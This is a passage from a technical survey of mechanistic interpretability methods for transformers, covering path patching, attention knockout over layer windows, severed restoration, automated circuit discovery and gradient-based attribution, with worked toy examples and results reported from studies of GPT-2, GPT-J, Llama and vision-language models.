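| Queries at the shape word (8 heads) | The letter in the source's requested shape, located in the target image | 81.0% |
| Keys of the image (8 heads) | The letter at the position where the target's shape appears in the source image | 83.1% |
| Both | The letter at the position the source run had selected | 95.0% |

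In all three cases, the model read the letter itself from the target image, so the queries carried the request and the keys carried the layout.

Another way to separate the inputs is to freeze the receiver's attention weights. This separates all routes that change where the head attends from those that change what it copies, as *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) patches the two kinds of input separately, using methods it calls Q-patching and V-patching. It combines them in a five-stage search for the heads that track entities as they swap places.

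Testing a path with two or more edges takes an extra step, because the change has to pass through each receiver in turn. Gandikota and colleagues proposed that 16 "binding" heads at the shape word select a panel, and that 16 "relay" heads carry the selection to the colon where the answer begins. They patched the binding heads with outputs from the source run. Then, in a separate, otherwise unedited run, they gave only the relay heads the values this patch had produced at the shape word. The model answered from the source's panel 89.0% of the time. When they kept the binding patch but gave the relay heads their original values, the model returned to its original answer 99.8% of the time. Together, these results are strong evidence for the whole chain on this task.

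A single-edge test does not isolate one path, because it covers every complete path that includes the edge, whatever comes before the sender or after the receiver. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) criticises standard path patching for this and presents a method that changes one complete path from input to output. The method recovers the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues described.

### Corrupting every other path

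Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) reverse the test in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*. They specify a set of paths that should be sufficient for a behaviour, corrupt all the others, and measure how much the output changes. If the specified paths are sufficient, the output should hardly change.

To do this, they rewrite the network so that each path has its own copy of the input. A network of two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, whose outputs are added to a residual stream computes

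$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input $x$ appears four times because there are four paths. Giving each appearance its own label produces

$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

Here $x_3$ feeds the path through both layers, $x_2$ the path through $f_1$ alone, $x_1$ the path through $f_0$ alone, and $x_0$ the path that skips both. If all four inputs are the same, the output is unchanged. To test whether the second layer uses the first layer's output, the experimenter sets $x_3$ to the corrupted input and leaves the other three clean.

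Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues score a claim by the proportion of the effect it explains:

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average change with only the other paths corrupted}}{\text{average change with every path corrupted}}$$

In the toy example, corrupting every path changes the logit difference by 5. If only the path through B matters, corrupting the direct path should change nothing. It changes the logit difference by 2, so this claim explains 1 − 2/5 = 60% of the effect. By the same calculation, the claim that only the direct path matters explains 40%.

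With separate copies of the input, path patching can test claims that edge patching can't express. Suppose one path runs from head 0.0 through an MLP block to head 1.0, and another runs from head 0.1 through the same block to head 1.1. To test whether only these two paths matter, we have to compute the block's output twice, once responding to head 0.0 for use in head 1.0 and once responding to head 0.1 for use in head 1.1. *How To Do Patching Fast* notes that the computation needed for such tests can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

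#### The induction-head test

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied the method to a standard account of induction heads. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a model with such heads predicts "athan". In this account, a previous-token head marks the first "athan" as coming after "N". The induction head's query from the second "N" matches that mark in the key, and its value copies "athan".

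The experiment used a model with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLP blocks. Head 0.0 is a previous-token head, and heads 1.5 and 1.6 are induction heads. The test data were the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 web texts. Corrupting every path through the two induction heads changed the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the actual next token, by an average of 0.702 per token. This baseline counts as 0% explained. The other differences in the table follow from the reported percentages.

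| Claim about the inputs of the induction heads | Proportion explained | Loss difference remaining |
|---|---|---|
| They do not matter | 0% | 0.702 |
| Query and value depend on the token itself, and the key depends on the previous-token head | 28.2% | 0.504 |
| First-layer heads can also supply information about those same tokens | 48.6% | 0.361 |
| Query and key can also match a sequence of up to three tokens | 55.2% | 0.314 |
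| The key for head 1.5 can also depend on the token that the head would copy | 73.5% | 0.186 |

Testing the value, query and key inputs separately helped the researchers decide what to add. The first refinement raised the proportion explained from 64.1% to 86.2% for the value and from 48.7% to 72.6% for the query. For the key, it rose only from about 53% to 55.8%, which suggested that the key depended on tokens further back.

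The last refinement came from looking at individual tokens where the claim failed. Many were names that had appeared earlier in the text. Head 1.5 seemed to make such tokens more likely whether or not the preceding tokens matched. The three-token version explained about 76% of the effect on tokens where induction helps, but only 46% on uncommon tokens that had already appeared.

The standard account describes a real mechanism, but it explains little more than a quarter of what these two heads do on ordinary text. Corrupting only the proposed paths would have shown a large effect without revealing how much of the heads' behaviour the account leaves out.

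A claim can also score highly while leaving out components the model uses. Suppose the output is the majority vote of five identical components. A claim that includes any three of them will explain 100% of the effect, although the model uses all five. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore treat the score as a measure of sufficiency, not completeness.

It also matters whether absolute values are taken before or after averaging. If corrupting the other paths changes the loss by +1 on one prompt and −1 on another, the average change is 0 but the average absolute change is 1. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues used averages to compare their circuit with the full model, so opposite errors could have cancelled.

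### Letting intermediate heads respond

*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* uses a variant called total-effect path patching. The experimenter corrupts the sender in a clean run without freezing anything, records the receiver's changed output, and inserts it into a second clean run. The measured effect includes any signal that other heads relayed from the sender to the receiver.

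Adding a third head, C, to the toy example shows the difference. Let C output half of A, and let B add the outputs of A and C, so that on the clean prompt B is still 2 + 1 = 3 and the logit difference is still A + B = 5. Wang and colleagues' method freezes C at 1, so corrupting A reduces B to 1 and the logit difference falls by 2. In the total-effect version, C falls to 0 as well, so B falls to 0 and the logit difference falls by 3, with the extra 1 coming from A's effect on B through C.

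The paper reports an edge from head 10.2 to head 14.23 in its circuit for deductive reasoning. Any head in layers 11 to 13 could have relayed some of that effect, so the paper describes its edges as causal dependencies, not verified direct connections. The variant also inserts the receiver's output, so it doesn't show whether the signal arrived through the query, the key or the value.

The score also favours receivers that have a large effect on the answer. A receiver that controls 30% of the answer and gets half of its relevant input from the sender scores about 0.15. Another that controls 5% of the answer and depends entirely on the sender scores only about 0.05, even though its link to the sender is stronger. Wang and colleagues' version has the same property because it also measures the effect at the answer. Dividing the score by the receiver's own effect on the answer would better measure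 how much the receiver depends on the sender, provided that effect isn't close to zero.

### Change at the receiver and change at the answer

Some studies use the term "path effect" for a change in the receiver, without measuring how that change affects the model's answer. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a small transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in collider experiments, as coming from either top quarks or lighter quarks and gluons. For each edge, they restored the sender's clean output in a corrupted run and measured the length of the resulting change in the receiver's output vector.

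Their eleven path effects range from 0.683, for head 1.1 to head 3.3, to 1.454, for head 0.1 to head 1.1. The intervals are narrow, with the largest effect's running from 1.417 to 1.494. But the effects measure the size of the change in the receiver, and a large change there may not matter to the classification. If the logit difference in the toy example were A + 0.1B, patching the path from A to B would still change B by 3 but would change the answer by only 0.3. The effects are also lengths, which have no sign, so they can't show whether a change helps or harms the right answer. Since nothing was frozen, the effect of 1.351 from head 0.1 to head 3.3 includes anything the heads in between relayed.

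Rai and Ganguly measured effects on the answer separately, by restoring one head at a time and calculating the recovery fraction. They report +4.25 for head 0.1 and −2.95 for head 1.1. The corruption had barely changed the average logit difference, which was 0.021 on clean jets and 0.089 on corrupted ones, so the fraction's denominator is only −0.068. Applied to these averages, a recovery of +4.25 means that restoring head 0.1 *lowered* the logit difference for "top quark" by 0.29, and −2.95 means that restoring head 1.1 raised it by 0.20. It is hard to justify calling head 0.1 the primary source of the signal on this evidence, although other experiments in the paper point to the head's importance.

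A recovery fraction is informative only if the corruption removes most of the behaviour. When ranking heads, *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* discards pairs of prompts whose logit differences are less than 0.5 apart. Reporting the raw change in logits beside the fraction would also show when the corruption had too little effect.

### Implementation traps

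Path-patching code can run without errors and still test the wrong thing. This can happen in pass 3, where the receiver is usually one of the frozen heads. The code has to compute the receiver's new query, key or value from the altered residual stream and save it before restoring the frozen value. If it saves the frozen value instead, every edge will appear to have no effect.

Hook placement is another source of mistakes. A hook is code that reads or replaces an activation at a particular point in the computation. Many implementations add the heads of a layer together when they apply the output matrix $W_O$, so a hook after that point changes the whole layer. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* places its hooks just before $W_O$, where each head still has its own output. A misplaced hook can produce a plausible result, so it's worth testing the code on an edge whose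 effect is already known.

Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Mistral-7B has 32 query heads per layer but only 8 sets of keys and values, so changing one key affects four heads. To patch the key for a single head, the code needs a separate copy for each query head, which the TransformerLens library can provide. Sharing can also hide an effect, because other heads in a group may do a similar job and outweigh the patched one, as *A Implies B* (2024) notes. The paper therefore patches Mistral's heads in groups as well as singly, and adds heads 9.25 and 9.26 to its circuit based on the combined evidence.

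Layer normalisation makes each part of a component's input depend on the rest. A simplified version, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, turns (6, 8) into (0.85, 1.13). If a patch changes the 6 to 0, the normalised vector becomes (0, 1.41), so the second entry grows even though the patch didn't change it. Wang and colleagues recompute normalisation, so they count this growth as part of the effect. Freezing the scale at its clean value would give (0, 1.13), which isolates the sender's own contribution. Either choice can be reasonable, but a study should use the same one throughout. In edge patching, the code should add the difference before normalisation.

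Token positions complicate path patching because the sender and receiver often act at different positions. The S-Inhibition heads write at "to" but read their values at the second "John", so patching their values at "to" would miss most of what they read. Position numbers also vary between sentence templates, so the code has to find "the second name" or "the last token" separately in each sentence. Wang and colleagues used only names, places and objects that are one token long, which keeps the clean and corrupted prompts aligned.

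A few checks catch many of these errors. Replacing a sender's clean output with itself should change nothing. In edge patching, patching all the edges that leave a component should give the same result as ordinary activation patching of that component. *The Key Handoff* (2026) reports a check of this kind on models that combine attention with other types of layer. Patching all the head outputs in a layer, together with the part of the residual stream that bypasses them, reproduced the full effect with zero error.

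## Tracing a route through a chosen band of layers

Path patching requires a researcher to specify which heads to test. A researcher who doesn't yet know which to choose, or who suspects that dozens contribute, can start more coarsely by finding the layers in which information moves from one token position to another. Only attention moves information between positions, so blocking it between two positions, a few layers at a time, shows in which layers the model depends on that connection.

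### Attention knockout

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, proposed this intervention and called it attention knockout. To stop the tokens in a set $T$ from reading the tokens in a set $S$, the experimenter overwrites the attention scores before the softmax:

$$\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}} \;\to\; -\infty \qquad \text{for all } t \in T,\ s \in S, \text{ in every head of layers } a \text{ to } b$$

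The softmax turns a score of $-\infty$ into a weight of exactly 0, and the remaining weights grow so that they still add up to 1. The rest of the model runs as usual.

The earlier head at "to" scores "Mary" at 3 and "John" at 1, which gives them weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If a knockout stops "to" from attending to "Mary", the weights become 0 and 1. The knockout therefore strengthens the wrong name as well as removing the right one, because the head now copies entirely from "John".

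Experimenters usually slide a window of layers through the model. If the window is five layers wide, they block layers 0 to 4, then 1 to 5, and so on, and plot the effect against the middle layer of each window. They often measure the effect as the relative change in the answer's probability, so a fall from 0.40 to 0.16 counts as −60%.

### Factual recall in GPT-2 and GPT-J

Geva and colleagues studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which names a subject and a relation and which the model should complete with "Apple". They used about 1,200 prompts that each model already completed correctly. They tested the 48-layer version of GPT-2 with windows of nine layers and the 28-layer GPT-J with windows of five. In each window, they stopped the last token from attending to either the subject tokens or all the other tokens, which express the relation.

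Blocking the subject lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%, with the largest drops in the middle and upper layers. Blocking the relation in earlier layers lowered it by 35% to 45%. The relation's effect came in earlier layers than the subject's whether the subject appeared first in the sentence or later. When the last token could read only one subject token, the prediction usually stayed the same if that was the final token of the subject's name.

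Further experiments suggested what happens before and after each crossing. Setting the MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero in ten early layers removed about 88% of the subject-related words that Geva and colleagues could decode there, compared with less than 30% for attention outputs. They inferred three steps:

1. Early MLP blocks add facts about the subject at its last token.
2. The last token of the prompt reads the relation.
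3. The last token then reads the subject, and attention heads extract the fact that the relation asks for.

For 68.2% of the prompts given to GPT-2, at least one layer's attention output at the last token already pointed to the final answer. That share fell to 30.2% when the last token couldn't attend to the subject.

The idea that information gathers at one set of tokens before moving to the last token has held up in newer kinds of model. In *From Senses to Decisions*, Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026) applied knockout with seven-layer windows to models that process video with sound. Audio and video information entered the question tokens in the middle layers, then moved to the last token in late layers. No important information moved directly from the audio or video to the last token. But when the prompt contained several separate images and audio clips, information followed parallel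 routes instead of this single sequence.

The same study shows why attention weights can't replace the intervention. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, the last token's attention to video rose sharply at layer 31 and stayed high, but blocking that attention from layer 31 onwards left accuracy unchanged at 42.24%. The attention was going to "sinks", tokens that attract a lot of attention without supplying useful information.

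### Freezing one type of component

An older test is designed to show which type of component carries information forward at a single token. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) added noise to the subject's vectors in 1,000 factual prompts, which lowered GPT-2 XL's average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the clean residual stream at the last subject token, in layer 15 alone, recovered 8.7 percentage points.

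They then severed part of the route. They froze the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values, restored the same clean state and measured the recovery again. The restored state could now reach the answer only by routes that avoided those MLP blocks. The share of the effect that depends on the frozen components is

$$\text{share lost} = 1 - \frac{\text{recovery with the components frozen}}{\text{recovery with nothing frozen}}$$

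If restoring a state recovers 6 points normally and 1.5 with the MLP blocks frozen, freezing them removes 75% of the effect. Meng and colleagues found that states in the lowest layers lost their effect when the MLP blocks were frozen, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention instead produced no similar gap. They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers are essential for recalling the fact.

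The test freezes the MLP blocks together, so it doesn't show which one matters. It also doesn't establish where the model stores a fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) showed that editing weights elsewhere can change the fact too.

The result for attention is weaker evidence than it appears. If the subject is "Space Needle" and the experimenter restores the state at its last token, the earlier tokens stay corrupted because they can't receive information from later ones. Attention at the restored token can therefore change only through its query or by reading from its own position. Freezing it may have little effect even if attention combines "Space" with "Needle" in a normal run.

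Results from other models fit this explanation. In GPT-J, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) found that restoring early attention outputs at the last subject token had a strong effect, yet the severed test suggested that attention was not an important mediator. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found the same conflict in Qwen models. They severed the layers where the restoration effect was most concentrated:

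| Model | Share lost, attention severed | Share lost, MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

In this test, severing attention made little difference in the two Qwen-based models. But when Choe and colleagues set attention outputs at the last subject token to zero in five consecutive early layers, those models produced far fewer words related to the subject. They attribute the conflict to other routes that bypass the severed attention. The experiments also differ in that zeroing removes the constant part of an output and the second experiment scores different words. Early attention probably matters for recall in these models, but the comparison doesn't show why severing it had so little effect.

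The pattern can also vary within a model family. Blocking early layers did the most damage through the MLP blocks in LLaMA-3.1-8B but through attention in LLaMA-3.2-3B, so the three steps found in GPT-2 need to be retested in each new model.

### Routes through intermediate tokens

Knockout removes a direct link, but the information may still reach the target through a token in between. For example, a prompt might have four tokens: a start token, a source, a middle token and a target. The source holds a signal of 1 and the others hold 0. The model has two attention layers with one head each, and the heads copy what they read without changing it.

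- In layer 1, the middle token gives 0.5 of its attention to the source and 0.5 to the start token. The other tokens read only the start token.
- In layer 2, the target gives 0.4 to the source, 0.4 to the middle token and 0.2 to the start token.

After layer 1, the middle token holds 0.5. In layer 2, the target receives 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 directly and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 through the middle token, for a total of 0.6.

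| Link removed in both layers | Signal at the target |
|---|---|
| None | 0.60 |
| Target reading source | 0.33 |
| Middle reading source | 0.40 |
| Both of these | 0 |
| Target reading middle | 0.67 |

Removing the direct link takes away 0.4, but the signal falls by only 0.27 because the target's remaining weights, 0.4 and 0.2, grow to 0.67 and 0.33. The target now receives 0.67 × 0.5 = 0.33 through the middle token. Removing the target's link to the middle token instead raises the signal, because the extra attention goes to the source. If the model answers correctly whenever the signal is above 0.3, it still answers correctly when either route is removed and fails only when both are.

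Lee and Clark (2026), in *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling*, call the set of indirect routes between two tokens their "runway". They show that a source's influence on a target over $r$ layers is at most a constant times the matching entry of

$$(I + A_r)(I + A_{r-1})\cdots(I + A_1)$$

where $A_\ell$ is the matrix of attention weights in layer $\ell$ and $I$ stands for the residual stream. For two layers this expands to $I + A_1 + A_2 + A_2A_1$, and the last term contains the two-step routes. In the example, the entry for source and target is 0 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. In a real model the product gives only an upper limit, because a token can attend strongly to another and take nothing relevant from it.

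In some models, each token can attend only to the most recent $W$ positions, so distant tokens have no direct link. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) notes that information can move at most $W-1$ positions per layer in such models. With $W = 128$, information from a word 300 positions back needs at least three layers to reach the last token, and blocking the last token from attending directly to that word would change nothing.

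Renormalisation causes another problem when the blocked token is a sink. Geva and colleagues found that blocking the first token of a prompt substantially lowered the answer's probability, whatever that token was. When they left it readable, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In GPT-J, the drop from blocking the relation in layers 5 to 20 shrank from about 20% to less than 5%. Sensible defaults are to leave the first token readable and to include a control that blocks a neighbouring token of no interest.

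An experimenter can also keep the attention weights fixed and replace only the values that a head reads from chosen tokens. This avoids renormalisation but needs a second prompt to supply the replacement values.

### A vision-language model with two open routes

Gandikota and colleagues combined these methods in their study of how Qwen3-VL-8B plans its answers. In the single-answer task described earlier, binding heads select a panel at the shape word, and relay heads carry the selection to the colon before the answer. Seven tokens separate the shape word from the colon. The percentages below cover only cases that the model answers correctly when nothing is blocked.

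| Attention blocked in all heads and layers | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|
| Colon reading the shape word | 99.7% |
| The seven tokens in between reading the shape word | 90.6% |
| Both | 25.3% |
| Control: all eight reading the token before the shape word | 99.9% |

The third row shows that the colon depends on the shape word and that either route is usually enough. The first row alone would suggest that the colon doesn't depend on the shape word.

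Blocking only the 16 relay heads at the colon from reading any of the text left 7.8% of answers correct. This closes both routes at their last step, because the relay heads can no longer read the shape word or the tokens in between. As a control, Gandikota and colleagues blocked 16 random heads, each from the same layer as the relay head it replaced, and 99.8% of answers remained correct. The drop in accuracy therefore comes from blocking these particular heads, not from blocking that many heads at those depths.

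The next step of the mechanism also had a backup. At the colon, 32 "gaze" heads attend to the chosen panel and retrieve its letter, but when these heads were blocked from the image, 88.2% of answers were still correct. Gandikota and colleagues searched for other heads at the colon that might have taken over and found none. The tokens between the shape word and the colon had also retrieved the letter. When those tokens were blocked from the image as well, only 2.6% of answers remained correct.

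A second task asked for the letters in several matching panels, so the model had to keep track of its progress. Gandikota and colleagues copied the residual stream from a comma in one list to the colon of another prompt, where the model had not yet written anything. The first list had used panels 2 and 4. The second image had matching shapes in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6, so each way of recording progress predicted a different answer:

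- a count of two letters would lead to panel 3, the third match
- a list of used panels would lead to panel 1
- a position, "done up to panel 4", would lead to panel 6

Copying the state at layers 13 to 18 led to panel 3 in 78% to 91% of cases, while copying it at layer 20 led to panel 6 in 98.4%. The same token thus carries a count at layers 13 to 18 and a position at layer 20, so a claim about what a token carries has to specify the layers.

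### Choosing the width of the window

A narrow window can miss a link that the model uses in several layers, since information blocked in one layer can cross in the next. Geva and colleagues repeated their test with widths from 1 to 21. The two stages appeared at almost every width, but in GPT-2 blocking the relation in a single layer had no noticeable effect. Wider windows caused larger drops but make it harder to locate the crossing. In restoration experiments, Meng and colleagues likewise used a wide window, restoring ten consecutive MLP or attention outputs at once because restoring a single one had almost no effect.

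Overlapping windows of layers can narrow the band. Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, studied Laya, a 28-layer model that chooses between options, each with a name and a description. Laya scores each option at a marker token placed before it. The researchers moved each name to another option's description and counted how often a fine-tuned version of the model followed the name. They then stopped each marker from reading its own option's name. The results below are for 160 questions of two types that were not used to select the layers.

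| Layers in which markers can't read names | Choices that follow the name |
|---|---|
| None | 75.0% |
| 12 to 15 | 65.0% |
| 14 to 17 | 19.4% |
| 16 to 19 | 18.8% |
| 18 to 21 | 57.5% |
| All 28 | 1.9% |

The two effective windows share layers 16 and 17, and the windows on either side contain neither. Blocking one layer at a time confirmed that layer 16 matters most, although blocking any single layer had less effect than blocking four. Khan and colleagues had predicted that the crossing would occur in the first third of the network, which is a good reason to sweep every layer instead of only the expected ones.

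The controls make the result more specific. Stopping markers from reading the question, the text or the other options changed the rate by at most 5.9 points in any window. Stopping them from reading their own descriptions in layers 14 to 17 raised the rate from 75.0% to 90.6%, so names and descriptions compete. When names and descriptions were correctly matched, blocking the names in those layers only lowered accuracy from 90.3% to 90.0%. Testing random bands of layers of the same width would be another useful control.

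State patching offers an independent check on the band. Khan and colleagues copied clean states into a run with swapped names, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the right option's lead recovered on the question types used for selection:

| Clean states copied | Layer 12 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name tokens | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
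| Markers | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Repairing works only at the names before their information reaches the markers, and only at the markers afterwards. The two rows cross at layer 16, which matches the knockout results.

Blocking a link in even a wide window of layers can have little effect if the model can read the same information in layers outside the window. In the list task, Gandikota and colleagues blocked the link from the letter just written to the latest comma. When they blocked it in every layer, the model repeated the letter in 67.8% of cases. When they blocked it only in layers 0 to 24, or only in layers 20 to 35, 96.9% of answers were still correct. A sweep with windows of five or ten layers would probably have found no effect, so a sweep should include a run that blocks the link in every layer.

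Another option is to block a link in every layer from a starting layer to the last, and vary the starting layer. Gandikota and colleagues used this method to hide the next matching panel from the text. The model skipped to the following match in 84.8% of cases when they hid the panel starting at the first layer, 72.2% at layer 20, 37.4% at layer 21 and 2.8% at layer 25. By layer 25 the model had nearly always made its choice, so hiding the panel rarely changed it.

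### What a layer band can establish

The Laya result supports a claim such as "in layers 14 to 17, information moves directly from the options' names to their markers, and the model's tendency to follow names depends on this". The claim specifies two sets of tokens, a direction and a range of layers. It doesn't identify the heads, separate queries and keys from values, or specify where the information goes next.

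In the Mary and John prompt, knockout could stop "to" from attending to the second "John" in layers 7 and 8. A large drop would be consistent with the S-Inhibition account, but the knockout would affect all 24 heads in those layers, and only four of them are S-Inhibition heads. Testing the edge from head 8.6 to the query of head 9.9 requires path patching, because both heads act at "to". The signal between them stays at that position in the residual stream, so there is no attention link for knockout to block.

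A null result supports a weaker conclusion than a positive one. It shows that the direct link in those layers is unnecessary when every other route is open. To claim that no information passes between two tokens, an experimenter would also have to block the routes through the tokens in between.

Sometimes a band is the most precise description available. Khan and colleagues found no small group of heads behind the name effect. Replacing the outputs of the ten most important heads with their averages lowered the rate only from 75.0% to 66.9%. Replacing 40 lowered it to 40.6%, but also cut accuracy on correctly matched options from 90.3% to 74.7%. Attention was no guide to which heads to choose, because across all 448 heads, a head's attention to the names had essentially no correlation with its effect (0.01). In the vision-language model, by contrast, the search narrowed the last step of the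 route to 16 relay heads, which made it possible to test the chain from head to head.

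## Finding candidate paths when there are too many to test by hand

Exact path patching takes too many runs to test every edge, so narrowing a band of layers to particular heads and edges requires a search. GPT-2 small has 28,512 edges between heads, and each requires at least one separate run per pair of prompts. With 200 pairs, that is 5.7 million runs. Llama-3.1-70B, with 80 layers of 64 heads, has about 39 million edges counted the same way, before separating them by token position.

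Researchers use three families of shortcut:

- Pruning methods corrupt parts of the model, discard whatever makes little difference, and produce a circuit.
- Gradient methods estimate what patching would do and produce a ranked list of edges.
- Tracing methods work backwards from activations recorded in a single run and produce a graph for one prompt.

All of these outputs are candidates for a path test, and each family tends to miss different things.

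### Pruning by intervention

Wang and colleagues traced the IOI circuit backwards from the output by hand. ACDC, the method that *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced, automates a similar search. It starts with the whole model and a threshold, say 0.01, and works from the last component to the first:

1. Give one edge into the current component its corrupted value.
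2. Measure how much further this moves the output from that of the full model, for example by KL divergence.
3. If the change is below the threshold, leave the edge corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise restore it.
4. After testing every edge into the component, move to the one before it, skipping any component that no longer has a route to the output.

The surviving edges are the circuit. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit, and nothing in the method determines the right value.

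Since removed edges stay corrupted, small losses add up. If 100 edges each move the output by 0.009, each is below the threshold of 0.01, but removing all of them moves the output by 0.9.

Backups cause a different problem. Suppose two heads each pass on a signal of 3, and a later component uses the larger of the two. Corrupting the first edge leaves the component's signal at 3, so ACDC removes that edge. Corrupting the second edge then lowers the signal from 3 to 0, so ACDC keeps it. If ACDC had tested them in the opposite order, it would have kept the other edge. An edge missing from the circuit may therefore still carry the signal in the intact model.

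Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) add in *APP* that circuits found automatically can omit components that work against the right answer. For example, a search that selects components only by drops in the logit difference would omit the Negative Name Movers.

Andersen and colleagues' method, accelerated path patching, first removes some heads using little compute, then runs path patching on the rest. The first stage uses FLAP, a technique for making models smaller, which scores each head from its weights and activations. FLAP alone tends to discard heads that matter only for particular prompts, such as induction heads. They therefore add a contrastive version, which multiplies the size of the weights by the difference between activations on clean and corrupted prompts, so a head that behaves the same on both scores close to zero.

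Some heads necessary for a task behave almost identically on both prompts, so the method keeps every head that survives pruning in either version. It prunes up to the point just before performance drops sharply.

Across five tasks and four models of up to 7 billion parameters, this first stage removed an average of 56% of the heads. If the remaining 44% are spread evenly over the layers, they form about 19% (0.44²) of the original pairs. The whole procedure needed 60% to 93% less computation than path patching the full model.

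The accelerated search misses some of the heads that ordinary path patching selects. Depending on the task, it recovered 52% to 78% of them on average. It found 18 of 21 heads on IOI in GPT-2 small, but only 92 of 193 in GPT-2 large, where the resulting circuit restored 68% of the logit difference, compared with 93% for the larger circuit from ordinary path patching. The pruning stage had discarded 90 of those 193 heads before path patching could test them. The search also ignores MLP blocks.

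### Estimating effects from gradients

A gradient measures how fast the logit difference changes as an activation changes. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the result of patching without doing it. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, write the estimate for an edge from sender $u$ to receiver $v$ as

$$\text{effect of patching} \approx (z_u^{*} - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v M(x)$$

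where $z_u$ and $z_u^{*}$ are the sender's clean and corrupted outputs, and $\nabla_v M(x)$ is the gradient of the measure with respect to the receiver's input on the clean prompt. In the toy example used for path patching, A's output changes by −2, and each unit at B's input is worth 1.5 in the logit difference. The estimate is −2 × 1.5 = −3, which is exactly what path patching gave.

For each pair of prompts, one clean run, one corrupted run and one backward pass give these numbers for every edge, so 200 pairs take 600 passes instead of 5.7 million. The method takes less compute than ACDC, and earlier work cited by Haklay and colleagues found that it also outperformed ACDC's greedy search.

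#### Where the estimate fails

The formula assumes that the gradient stays the same all the way from the clean value to the corrupted one. Attention often breaks this assumption. Suppose a head chooses between "Mary" and "John", and let $d$ be the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". The weight on "Mary" is

$$\sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

If $d$ is 6 on the clean prompt and −6 on the corrupted one, patching lowers the weight from 0.998 to 0.002, a change of −0.995. But at $d = 6$ the weight is close to its maximum, so the curve is almost flat, with a gradient of 0.0025. The estimate is −12 × 0.0025 = −0.03, about 3% of the true effect. The edge would therefore rank near the bottom of the list, even though patching it reverses the head's attention.

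The estimate can also be too large. If the clean $d$ is 0, the gradient is at its maximum, 0.25. The estimated change for a patch that lowers $d$ by 12 is then −3, although the weight can't fall by more than 0.5.

#### Integrated gradients and relevance patching

Integrated gradients fix this by averaging the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted values. In the example that starts at $d = 6$, four evenly spaced points are 4.5, 1.5, −1.5 and −4.5. The gradients there are 0.011, 0.149, 0.149 and 0.011, which average 0.080. The estimate becomes −12 × 0.080 = −0.96, close to the true −0.995, but requires four backward passes instead of one.

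*S^3martCirc* (2026) describes the combined method, EAP-IG, as giving more accurate scores than plain attribution patching. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two versions. One gradually changes the prompt's input embeddings from clean to corrupted, and the other changes activations inside the model. Changing the whole prompt affects many components at once, so the score for any single edge is still an estimate.

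Relevance patching keeps the same formula but replaces the ordinary gradient with one from a modified backward pass. This pass treats some nonlinear steps as constants and lets the signal through others unchanged, so flat regions no longer block it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses relevance patching as a direct replacement for integrated gradients when scoring both components and edges. The choice of rules for the backward pass matters for path tracing because a rule that treats attention weights as constants, for example, would remove every effect that travels through a query or a key.

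#### How close the estimates come to exact patching

Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, compared exact patching and attribution in Llama-3.1-70B. The model had to continue patterns such as AAABAAA. The researchers measured how much restoring each of the model's 5,120 heads in a corrupted prompt raised the right answer's probability, once with each method.

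| Comparison of estimated and exact effects | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation of effect sizes | 0.983 |
| Correlation of ranks over all heads | 0.60 |
| Overlap of the top 20 heads | 95% |
| Overlap of the top 50 heads | 90% |
| Overlap of the top 150 heads | 91% |

The first two rows are compatible because a few large effects can dominate the first correlation, while the second weights every head equally, including the many whose effects are probably close to zero. An estimate can therefore be good enough to pick 20 candidates but unreliable for deciding whether the 2,000th head matters more than the 3,000th. So if a test uses ordinary heads from the same layers as controls for a path's sender, the effects of those heads should come from exact patching.

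The comparison covers only whole heads in one model. Agreement could be worse for edges, because an edge into a query or key passes through the receiving head's softmax, where saturation is a particular risk.

### Tracing from recorded activations

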